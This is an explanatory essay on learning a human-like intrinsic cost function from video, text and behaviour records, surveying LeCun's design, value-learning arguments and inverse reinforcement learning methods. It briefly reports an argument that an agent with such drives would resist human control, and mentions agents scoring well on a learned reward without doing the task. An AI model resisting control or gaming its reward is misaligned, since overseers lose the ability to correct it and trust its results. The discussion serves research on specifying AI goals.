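# Learning a human-like intrinsic cost function from video, text and other records of behaviour

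## What would it mean to learn an intrinsic cost function from recordings of people?

An intrinsic cost function is the built-in signal that tells a learning agent how bad its present situation is for it. In people, pain and hunger are such signals. People don't have to learn that a burnt hand hurts, and they learn many other things, such as keeping away from hot stoves, because of pain. A machine that is meant to learn in the same way needs a similar signal, which somebody has to specify. It is easy to write a formula for a low battery, but nobody knows how to write one for the distress of a person standing next to the machine.

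Records of human life, such as home video, novels, court reports and logs of what people clicked on, are plentiful. If hunger and loneliness shape what people do, perhaps an algorithm could infer them from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the general technique of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Recovering the built-in signal, rather than something people acquired later in life, is much more ambitious than finding some reward function that fits the behaviour.

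### Reward, cost and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from rewards and punishments. When a woman comes home hungry, for example, her *state* is everything about her situation that affects what happens next, including how hungry and tired she is and what is in the fridge. Her *actions* are the things she could do now, such as cook or lie down on the sofa. A *policy* is a rule that determines what she does in each state, or the probability that she does it. *Reward* is a number that measures how good a situation is for her at that moment. *Cost* is the same number with the sign reversed, so a designer can specify either one.

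Suppose that hunger costs her 4 points per half-hour and that the effort of cooking costs 1. If she cooks, the next half-hour costs 5 and the rest of the evening costs nothing. If she lies down, every half-hour costs 4. On immediate cost the sofa wins, but over two hours it costs 16 and cooking costs 5. Reinforcement learning compares totals of this sort. In the usual set-up, as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it (Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*), a system gets a reward function and a discount factor, and learns the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

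V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over possible outcomes. V is the *value function*, the total future reward expected from state s under a given policy. A learned estimate of it is often called a *critic*. With γ at 0.9, the two-hour total is about −13.8 for the sofa and −5 for cooking, so she should still cook.

Value can rise while reward stays low. When the onions are in the pan, she is as hungry as before, so her reward is still low, but the value of her state has gone up because dinner is near. An observer sees her walk to the stove but doesn't see the 4 points.

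### The cost module in LeCun's design

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, uses the phrase "intrinsic cost" in its design for autonomous machines. In its deliberate mode, the proposed agent works in a loop. A perception module estimates the current state. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model, a learned simulator, predicts the resulting states. A cost module gives each predicted state a single number for the agent's "discomfort", and the actor revises the sequence until the total is low. The agent then carries out the first action and starts again.

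The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost (IC) and a trainable critic (TC), each a weighted sum of smaller terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)  and  TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The intrinsic terms ICᵢ are hard-wired. They take in the perceived state, or one that the world model predicts, and return the discomfort of that state alone. The critic learns to predict these costs from a memory of past states and their intrinsic costs. In the simplest scheme, training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its output for a state at time τ and the intrinsic cost a time δ later, (IC(s at τ+δ) − TC(s at τ))². In the kitchen example, a critic trained this way would learn to score onions in a pan as a good sign.

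LeCun wants the intrinsic part to be unchangeable, whether by learning or from outside, to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". An agent that could retrain its own pain might train it away. Fixing the intrinsic part protects its terms but not the balance between them, because a further module, the configurator, sets the weights uᵢ and can change them from task to task. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal.

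In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from the environment, and the agent can find out what earns it only by trying things. LeCun's intrinsic cost is instead a differentiable function inside the agent, so before acting, the agent can compute how a small change of plan would change its discomfort.

For a robot, the paper suggests that the module include counterparts of pain, hunger and instinctive fear, which would respond to excessive force on the body, dangerous heat or chemicals, low energy reserves and heavy power consumption. A legged robot might also have a term that favours standing up and walking. Curiosity, and a liking for actions with a visible effect on the world, would give the world model varied experience to train on. Social drives would lead the robot to seek human company, find praise rewarding, and respond to joy in people nearby as good and to their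 pain as unpleasant.

These suggestions differ greatly in difficulty. A voltmeter can measure the state of a battery, but "joy in nearby humans" requires a detector of joy, and first a decision about what counts as joy and whether a smile in a photograph qualifies. LeCun's paper gives no procedure for building the social terms, as Byrnes (2023) points out in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes also argues that an agent with these drives would probably resist human control.

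So the social terms are the natural place to try learning from recordings, although LeCun does not propose it. He lists inverse reinforcement learning among the ways to specify an agent's behaviour, and says that it yields a submodule of the critic. In his scheme, then, whatever a machine learns by watching people belongs with the learned estimates, not the hard-wired drives. An engineer could technically train a cost function on video, freeze it and install it as the intrinsic cost. The function would then be immutable, but it would not be innate in the sense that human drives are. If the algorithm had found what adults have learned to want, their acquired tastes would play the role in the robot that pain plays in people.

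LeCun has since left Meta, and his new company, AMI, builds world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports a seed round of about $1 billion, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) gives the figure as $1.03 billion. The technical core is still the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) of the 2022 paper, which predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of every pixel. Preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the approach in theory and showed, according to Tech Times, that current models remain brittle. In September he was still arguing for it at ECCV, a computer vision conference (Leiphone, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, 2026). All this effort goes into the world model, which the 2022 paper called arguably the main obstacle to progress. A better world model would help the hungry woman predict what follows from lying on the sofa, but not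 judge how bad hunger is.

### Four meanings of "learning what humans want"

People who talk about machines learning what humans want may have any of four aims in mind. These aims differ widely, as the example of a man who works Saturdays in a warehouse for the overtime pay shows.

The easiest aim is to predict his behaviour. A model might give a 90% chance that he takes the shift on an ordinary weekend and 40% when his daughter has a football match. It can do this without a reward function, given records of enough past Saturdays. It will also predict his mistakes, such as forgetting to claim the overtime, without having to label them as mistakes.

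Recovering his learned values means finding out what he has come to want, which certainly includes money and perhaps a reputation for reliability. Russell observes that newborns lack the culturally informed preferences of adults, and suggests that people acquire some of these by something like inverse reinforcement learning, adopting preferences that would explain the behaviour of those around them. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) distinguishes learned values that keep their appeal after the original reward has gone from those that lose it. If the currency collapsed, for example, the man would soon stop collecting banknotes, but he might go on being punctual for the rest of his life.

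His innate reward is the signal that genetically specified circuits in his brain produce, and it presumably has no term for money. Food and warmth are better candidates, perhaps along with other people's approval, and he came to value money because it reliably came before such things. Had he grown up in a village without money, the same innate reward would have left him with different learned values. An observer cannot simply deduce the innate reward from a list of what bodies need. Animals cannot observe their own evolutionary fitness, so evolution can only favour reward functions that tended to produce fitness in past environments, and these may look odd. Sotala describes a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which agents could do nothing to raise their fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function for them rewarded simple behaviours in "childhood" that only became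 useful later, much as play does.

The last aim is to learn a utility function, a score for outcomes, that would be good to maximise. The previous two aims don't provide one, because a machine that maximised the man's earnings would fill his Sundays with work, and one that maximised his innate reward might do best by drugging him. Even a perfect account of his wishes would not be enough, because it would leave out the wishes of other people, such as his daughter.

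An intrinsic cost module needs the innate reward, or something close to it, whereas most writing on value learning is about recovering learned values or a good utility function. Confusing these aims matters in practice because they differ on whether the goal should belong to the person or the machine. In a later talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell (2023) says that a robot that sees he likes coffee in the morning should make him a cup, not want to drink one itself. He calls goals like wanting coffee indexical, because they refer to whoever has them, and adds that humans have a lot of them. Hunger and pain are among the clearest examples. Copying them into a machine gives it needs of its own, which LeCun's design is meant to do and Russell warns against.

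One reason to prefer the innate reward to a list of adult preferences is that preferences without their reasons do not extend well to new situations. Sotala takes an example from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner also owned the air above the land to an unlimited height. When aeroplanes arrived, a record of landowners' past preferences would not have shown whether to ban flights. Congress and the courts could settle the matter because they could ask what owning land was for. A machine that had the sources of human reward, and learned from them as people do, might be able to work out new values when the world changed. This hope depends on the machine having a similar upbringing as well as a similar reward.

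### The human record as evidence

Russell (2017) makes the best-known case for learning from the record of human life in his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*. He expects machines to read everything that people have ever written, and observes that most of it concerns "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". A learner can use the actions as evidence about the preferences of the people who took them, and the upset as evidence about everyone else's. One of his examples is a passport official who takes bribes to feed his family and send his children to school. A machine that understood this motive would help him send his children to school, but would not start taking bribes itself.

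The passage is about writing, but in the later essay Russell counts all human behaviour, "broadly construed", as evidence, including inaction, artifacts and social structures. That plainly includes film of people going about their lives. Film might even be a better source than writing for the bodily drives, since people seldom write down that they shifted in an uncomfortable chair.

Russell's argument gives limited support for learning an intrinsic cost, for two reasons. First, he uses "human values" to mean whatever people would prefer their lives to be like. This is an adult's considered preference, many steps removed from the innate reward, so the record could be ample for his purpose and still contain little information about hunger as a built-in signal. Second, he wants the machine to stay uncertain about human preferences, and in the 2023 talk he explicitly rejects building in a fixed,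 known objective. An engineer who distilled the record into a cost function and then froze it would be using Russell's evidence but removing the uncertainty that is his main safeguard.

Russell concedes that the evidence is skewed, because books are mostly about kings, princes and elite white men. People also fail at what they attempt, so a machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the player wanted to lose. And behaviour offers no evidence about areas of possible experience in which nobody has yet had to choose.

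*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes three assumptions that researchers make when they learn preferences from behaviour: that people approximately maximise expected utility, that a utility or reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. It argues that human cognition is limited, that some values cannot be measured on a common scale, and that people construct preferences as they go along. These objections do not all apply equally to an intrinsic cost, because a brain's reward circuits might well produce something like a single number even if no single number could sum up what an adult cares about. But anyone hoping to infer that number from behaviour still has to assume some link between reward and action, and the usual assumption is the first one the paper disputes, that people approximately maximise expected utility.

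Sotala objects that a preference, as economists define it, is a black box that turns situations into choices. In one experiment, three-year-olds chose between pointing at a tray with five treats and a tray with two, knowing they would get the other tray. Many pointed at the five, so their choices, taken at face value, show a preference for fewer treats. Sotala would therefore have a machine first map a person's sources of reward and then work out the person's values from those. His candidates include food, physical pain, the pleasantness of emotions and moral intuitions, though he says the list is only illustrative. He would leave the AI system to find the rest, given a suitable definition of a source of reward.

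## How do existing methods get a reward function out of behaviour?

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm takes a record of what someone did and a description of the situations they could be in and the actions open to them. It returns a reward for each situation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the rewards that best explain the record. The methods differ mostly in how they judge which rewards explain it best.

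### Rewards that make the observed policy optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In their simplest case, the world has a finite number of states, and the learner knows the person's whole policy and how likely each action is to lead from any state to any other. They assume that the policy is optimal and work out which reward functions would make it so.

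Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition in a few lines. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the person follows the policy, and Pₐ the table for some other action a. The policy is optimal if no single switch to another action would lead to better states. The reward of the present state doesn't matter here, because the person collects it whatever they do next. So in every state, and for every alternative a,

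P₁V ≥ PₐV

The values V depend in turn on the rewards R. A state is worth its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads, so V = R + γP₁V, or V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Everything to the left of R is known, so the condition is just a list of linear inequalities that the rewards must satisfy.

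Suppose a man has two rooms, a kitchen and a living room. From either room he can stay where he is or move to the other, and he always chooses the kitchen. The inequalities then require only that the reward of the kitchen be at least that of the living room. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 100 and 99, or −3 and −5. Unfortunately, so do 0 and 0, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero.

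To get a single answer, Ng and Russell add two preferences of their own, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes as heuristics for a good fit. The reward function should make the observed action beat the next best one by as wide a margin as possible, and it should be simple, with few rewards different from zero. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting problem as a linear programme, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly:

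maximise Σ (margin over the next best action) − λ Σ |R(s)|

Both sums run over all states, the inequalities above must hold, and no reward may exceed a cap in absolute value. The number λ sets the penalty on large rewards. For the man with two rooms, a cap of 1 and any λ below 2 give +1 for the kitchen and −1 for the living room. With λ above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and both rewards are zero again. The man's behaviour showed only that the kitchen ranks higher, so the sizes of the rewards depend on the cap and penalty the analyst chose.

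Komanduru and Honorio also analyse how much data the method needs when the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from observation. With n states and k actions, a version of the method needs a number of samples that grows as n² log(nk), provided that some reward function makes the observed policy strictly better than the alternatives. Doubling the number of states therefore roughly quadruples the data needed. The recovered reward is guaranteed to make the observed policy optimal in the real environment, but it may not be the reward the person had.

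### Matching feature counts

Nobody can list a separate reward for every state of a motorway. The usual solution is to describe each state by a set of *features*, such as which lane the car is in, and to make the reward a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The designer chooses the features φ, and the algorithm looks for the weights w. In a footnote to *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark that a driver's true reward is perhaps "personal happiness", and that the practical problem is to express it as a function of the state. Their experiment used lanes and distances to other cars instead.

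If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy depends only on how often each feature occurs when someone follows it. Abbeel and Ng write μ for the list of these discounted counts, so the value is w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …. If a machine's policy has the same counts as the expert's, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are. If the two lists are within a distance ε, the rewards differ by at most ε, provided the weights are no larger than 1 in total.

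The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy collected so far by the widest margin. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert a margin larger than ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then performs about as well as the expert.

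In one test, an author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on 1,200 samples per style and obtained policies that visibly copied each style, though they picked the final policies by inspection. The weights mostly made sense. Collisions had a weight of −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the style of hitting as many cars as possible. In another style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, crashing into the ones ahead. Here the middle lane received a weight of 0.81 and collisions received +0.009. The positive weight wrongly implies that the driver slightly liked collisions, though this error hardly affects how well the policy copies the driving.

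Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers performance, and they say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. That was enough for the engineering uses they had in mind. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known later application in which researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used the learned reward to train a helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. A performance guarantee is not enough for learning an intrinsic cost, because the goal there is to recover the reward itself.

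### Maximum entropy and noisy choice

People are also inconsistent. Suppose someone chooses between fruit and cake on 100 afternoons and takes fruit 73 times. If nothing else changes from day to day, a perfectly rational person would always take the better option. The mixture is optimal only if fruit and cake are worth exactly the same, which seems wrong. Feature matching reproduces the counts by mixing a policy of always taking fruit with one of always taking cake, but it doesn't show how much the person prefers fruit. In larger problems, many different mixtures produce the same counts.

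Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by assigning a probability to every path a person could take, where a path is a whole sequence of states and actions. Many probability distributions match the observed feature counts. They choose the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability as evenly as the counts permit and so adds no preference that the data do not require. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

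P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

R(path) is the path's total reward, which is the weights w times the path's feature counts. Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7.

The same formula can serve as a crude theory of human choice. *Noisy rationality* is the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often, with a temperature T that sets the amount of noise:

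P(option) ∝ exp(R(option) / T)

As the temperature T approaches zero, the person always takes the best option, and at a very high T they choose almost at random. Ziebart and colleagues leave the temperature out of their formula, which is the same as setting T to 1.

For fruit and cake, the odds of 73 to 27 must equal exp(gap / T), where the gap is the reward for fruit minus the reward for cake and T is the temperature. So the gap is T × ln(73/27), or about 0.99T. It is about 0.5 at temperature 0.5, 1.0 at temperature 1 and 2.0 at temperature 2, and all three pairs predict the same choices. Another thousand afternoons would give a better estimate of the ratio of the gap to the temperature but would not separate the two, so an observer who doesn't know how carelessly the person chooses can't tell how strongly they prefer fruit.

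Once the temperature is fixed, the algorithm finds the weights that make the observed paths as probable as possible. It does so by climbing the slope, or gradient, of the log-likelihood L, which has a simple form:

∇L(w) = f(observed) − Σ P(path) f(path)

The first term is the average feature counts in the data, and the second is the average the model predicts with its current weights. If people take fruit more often than the model predicts, the weight on fruit goes up. When this weight is zero, the model predicts fruit 50% of the time, so the gradient is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23. With a step size of 1, the weight becomes 0.23 and the prediction rises to 56%. The next step adds 0.17, and the weight keeps rising until it is about 0.99 and the prediction is 73%. At that point the counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee holds here as well. If each action has only one possible outcome,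 gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

The second term is harder to compute for longer paths. A drive through 30 junctions with three exits each has about 200 trillion possible routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by using two passes. The backward pass starts from the possible end points and computes, for each state, the summed exp(R) of all the ways to continue from it. Comparing these sums gives the probability of each action. The forward pass starts at the starting point, applies those probabilities step by step, and adds up the expected visits to each state. Multiplying the visits by the features gives the expected counts. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the method is only approximate and assumes that chance has little effect on how people behave.

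They tried it on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS receivers in 25 cabs recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. The model used 22 features, which covered the type of road, its speed, its number of lanes and the turns along the route. After discarding about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, the researchers trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403. When the model was given the start and end of a trip, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The model's route matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest route.

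The resulting function assigns a cost in seconds to turns and kinds of road, plus 1.4 seconds for every segment. Ziebart and colleagues assume that drivers trade off factors such as time, safety, stress and fuel, but only time appears explicitly in the learned function. If a driver avoids left turns, the model gives them a high cost, whether the driver finds them frightening or thinks they waste fuel.

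Other researchers apply noisy choice to each action separately, with P(action) ∝ exp(Q*), where Q* is the total reward expected from taking the action and then behaving optimally. The two formulas can give different predictions when routes overlap. Suppose three routes to the station are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn, as in Ziebart and colleagues' example. The path formula gives each route a third, while the action formula gives half to the route that stands alone and a quarter to each of the others. The action formula did slightly worse on the taxi data, with 77.3% of the distance shared.

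In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir proposed a Bayesian version of IRL, which combines prior knowledge with observed behaviour to produce a probability distribution over reward functions. With temperature 1 and no prior opinion about the person, 100 afternoons of choices between fruit and cake give a 95% probability that the reward gap is between about 0.55 and 1.44. A distribution fits Russell's wish that a machine stay uncertain about human preferences, but the uncertainty is only as reliable as the choice model behind it.

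### Neural networks and the price of planning

All of this depends on someone choosing good features. A neural network can replace the weighted sum and compute the reward from a raw description of the state. It can still be trained with the maximum entropy gradient, which raises the network's output for states that people visit more often than the model predicts and lowers it for states they visit less often.

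To know what the model expects, however, the algorithm has to work out how someone with the current reward would behave. This is a planning problem, and the algorithm has to solve it again whenever the reward changes. In Pittsburgh this was manageable because the map was known, and even there Ziebart and colleagues considered only reasonably good routes to save time. A robot arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million configurations, not counting speeds or the objects on the table. A network may need thousands of updates, with more planning after each one. Arora and Doshi list the disproportionate growth of computation among the main difficulties of IRL.

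*Guided Cost Learning* (2016), by Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, reduced the computation in the inner loop by sampling. The current policy generates some paths, and the algorithm weights each by exp(R) divided by the policy's probability of producing it. The weighted average estimates the expectation under the model without visiting every state. The algorithm then improves the policy a little under the current reward, which makes the next paths more useful. The algorithm trains the reward and policy together, so it never has to run the planner to completion.

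Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a contest between two networks, because estimates from whole paths proved too erratic. Their method is *adversarial IRL*. A classifier, the discriminator, looks at one action in one state and estimates the probability that it came from the expert and not from the current policy π:

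D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Only f has to be learned, since the policy's probabilities are known. In each round, the policy produces new behaviour, the discriminator trains to tell it from the expert's, and the policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). Suppose the policy starts by taking fruit and cake equally often. A perfectly trained discriminator would have exp(f) equal to the person's frequencies, 0.73 for fruit and 0.27 for cake. The policy's reward would then be ln(0.73/0.50), or +0.38, for fruit and −0.62 for cake, so it would shift towards fruit. When the policy takes fruit 73% of the time, the discriminator's best output is one half for both choices, and f is about 1.0 higher for fruit than for cake, the same gap that maximum entropy IRL finds at temperature 1.

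When actions have long-term consequences, f mixes the immediate reward with the value of what follows. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into a reward that depends on the state alone and a second network that captures reward shaping, meaning changes to the reward that don't alter the best behaviour. To test whether the reward part still worked when circumstances changed, they first learned a reward from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. They then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316. A policy transferred from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a similar contest that copies behaviour without recovering a reward, scored −59, and the ant did not move forwards at all.

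This is good evidence that a learned reward can carry over to a new body when a copied habit cannot. An intrinsic cost would have to carry over in the same way. But the demonstrations came from another program, which the researchers had trained on the true reward. That program had exactly one goal and pursued it about as well as the algorithm assumed, which isn't true of any person recorded on video. Inverse soft Q-learning, a later approach, drops the contest. It learns the long-term values of actions directly and calculates the reward from them.

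### Reward functions written as code

When a neural network computes the reward, an engineer can see that it gives a certain state a high number, but not why. Since coding models became good enough, researchers have had them write reward functions as ordinary programs. Earlier such systems needed a description of the task, or access to the true reward to grade each attempt. *GRACE* (Generating Rewards As Code), a paper from Apple, describes a method that needs only demonstrations (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, January 2026 version; first posted in 2025).

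A language model receives states from expert behaviour and writes a set of short Python functions, each of which takes a state and returns a number. The system scores them by the same measure as in adversarial IRL, so a function does well if it gives high rewards to the expert's states and low ones to states from other behaviour, such as random actions. An evolutionary search then improves the functions. The system picks one of the better functions and shows the language model its source code and some states it scored wrongly. The model writes a corrected version, and the best functions survive to the next round. The main settings were a population of 20 functions and 100 rounds. If necessary, an agent then trains on the winning function, and the system adds the agent's behaviour to the non-expert examples, in case the agent has found a way to score well without doing the task.

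BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert demonstrations per task, GRACE found functions that ranked all the expert states above the others, on new examples as well as old ones. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on these functions. Some of the success rates were as follows, with GAIL learning from 2,000 demonstrations per task:

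| Task | Trained on the true reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Put two balls in the right rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multi-task | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

BabyAI episodes end when the agent succeeds, and for both GRACE and GAIL the researchers counted only the last state of each demonstration as a good example. The algorithm was therefore given the moment of success, which home videos don't mark, and had to learn what distinguished it.

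GRACE had a smaller advantage on simulated walking robots. Ant agents trained on its reward scored 5,707 or 6,085, depending on the language model, against 5,521 for GAIL and 4,308 for adversarial IRL with 200 demonstrations each. GRACE scored at most 5,921 on a humanoid, while both older methods scored above 6,500. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language models had trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid. They used GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models might well do better.

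The third test used recordings of people operating the clock app on Android phones. From a dozen demonstrations of setting a timer, most of them used for training, GRACE produced a program that anyone who knows Python can check. It gives 0.2 for having the timer tab open, partial credit for each correct digit, and 100 when the digits match the request. According to a comment in the code, entering the digits counts as success even if the timer hasn't started, which is a mistake if the user needs the timer to run. If the reward function were a neural network, an engineer would probably discover such a mistake only after it caused a failure in use.

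GRACE also often proposed a reward that ignored the order of the doors when the task was to open two of them. When the task was to sort balls, it sometimes rewarded picking them up and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that one suitable bad example is enough to correct errors like these. They are less hopeful about raw images and sound, because it is hard to write a program that recognises a cat, for example. They suggest letting the code call trained image recognisers.

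The GRACE paper attributes the method's ability to learn from so few examples to the language model's earlier training. A model trained on text about timers hardly needs twelve demonstrations to predict what people do with them. The same would presumably happen with an intrinsic cost. Given a few evenings of the hungry woman in her kitchen, a language model would write a term for hunger at once, because its training text describes hunger, and the evenings would contribute little. The term might be right, but it would be evidence about what people write, and the behaviour would serve mainly to check it.

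### What the methods need to be given

None of these algorithms can start from behaviour alone. Classical IRL, as Arora and Doshi describe it, also requires a complete list of states and actions, a perfect record of which ones occurred, and the transition probabilities. A taxi on a known map nearly meets these requirements. In the kitchen, much of the relevant state is inside the woman. A camera records that she walks to the fridge at seven, but not her blood sugar or the lunch she missed. If the state doesn't include hunger, the algorithm has to assign the reward to something it does include, perhaps the fridge or the time of day.

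The reward function also has to be built from some set of features. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for every pair of state and action, a weighted sum can represent any reward function. But the algorithm then can't apply what it learns about one state to any other. A short list of features generalises better, but the reward can only depend on features its author thought to include. For example, no setting of Ziebart's 22 weights could represent that a driver was lonely. Neural networks and code allow many more features, but they too can only combine information that the input contains.

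The algorithm needs information about what other actions would have led to, because avoiding a hot stove is evidence about pain only if touching it would have hurt. Ng and Russell's method uses a table of the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Adversarial IRL replaces the table with an environment in which the policy can try actions, usually a simulator. Good simulators exist for walking robots, but a simulator of a family dinner would have to predict how the other people at the table react.

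Finally, each method contains a planner, a rule that predicts behaviour from a candidate reward so that the algorithm can compare the prediction with the record. Ng and Russell's planner predicts only actions that maximise the reward, while the maximum entropy planner also allows for mistakes, which are less likely the more reward they lose. If the woman lies down hungry because she has forgotten that there is soup in the fridge, an algorithm with either planner will infer that she doesn't much mind being hungry.

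## How far does behaviour settle the reward of a perfectly rational agent?

Suppose the hungry woman never forgets the soup. She knows what every action leads to, and she always takes one with the highest expected total reward. Suppose too that an observer knows her whole policy and how strongly she discounts the future. Even this observer could not work out her reward function. The problem is *identifiability*, which means whether any amount of the available data could single out one reward function. Real people also make mistakes, which add a separate ambiguity.

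### Units and the zero point

The best actions stay the same if every reward doubles or every state earns 5 extra points. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of four states whose rewards could equally well be 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They compare choosing between these scales to choosing whether to count in dollars or cents.

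That is fair as long as the learned reward is the agent's only reward. An engineer who adds a learned cost of loneliness to a hand-written cost of a low battery has to decide how much loneliness is as bad as a given loss of charge. Human behaviour can't show this, because people don't have batteries. The zero point also matters if the agent can stop. If being off counts as 0, ten more hours at −1 each are worse than switching off, but adding 2 points to each hour makes them better. Amin and Singh's agent never stops, so this problem doesn't arise in their setting.

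### Reward shaping

A harder ambiguity concerns when the reward arrives. Suppose one reward function gives the woman 0 for walking from the kitchen to the table and 1 for going on from the table to the meal, with no discounting. Another gives her 0.8 for reaching the table and 0.2 for going on to the meal. It subtracts 0.8 if she walks back to the kitchen, so she gains nothing by pacing back and forth. She receives 1 in total under either function, and she behaves identically.

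This is an example of *reward shaping*. The analyst picks any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and adds its change to the reward at each step:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the present state and s′ the next one. In the example γ is 1, Φ(table) is 0.8 and Φ is zero elsewhere:

kitchen → table: 0 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8

table → meal: 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) has a short derivation. Along a path, each step subtracts the potential that the step before it added, so only the two ends are left:

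new total = old total + γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

T is the number of steps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Φ as credit assigned to each state. The woman can't change her first state, and the term for the last state approaches zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount. If the woman starts at the table, her total discounted reward is 0.8 lower under the shaped reward, whatever she does next.

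The theorem also has a converse. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it, shaping is the only change of this kind guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every world, apart from rescaling and adding constants.

Shaping is a serious problem for anyone trying to find the innate reward. The man in the warehouse may get reward only from the dinner that his wages buy. Or he may get reward when the wages arrive and lose most of it when he spends them. With a suitable potential, both accounts predict the same behaviour on Saturdays, so that behaviour can't show whether money is a learned value or part of the innate reward.

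The potential can even be the value function itself. With γ at 0.9, the table has a value of 1 and the kitchen 0.9. Shaping by these values gives both steps towards dinner a reward of 0, and walking back from the table a reward of −0.19. Under this reward function, the woman gets nothing for reaching dinner and only avoids penalties for going the wrong way. Fu and colleagues show that adversarial IRL learns a reward of this type if nothing restricts it.

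Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom is left when the agent is noisily rational and the observer knows the temperature λ. They take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state at all. There is then exactly one reward function for which π is the best noisy policy and v is its value function:

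r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. A home with 100 states and five actions has 500 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 100 numbers needed are the values v, and behaviour in that one home gives no information about them.

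### When the world changes

These reward functions all produce the same behaviour, so it doesn't matter which one a robot gets as long as the world stays the same and the robot plans perfectly and discounts as the woman does. If the world changes, whether the choice matters depends on how the algorithm represents the reward.

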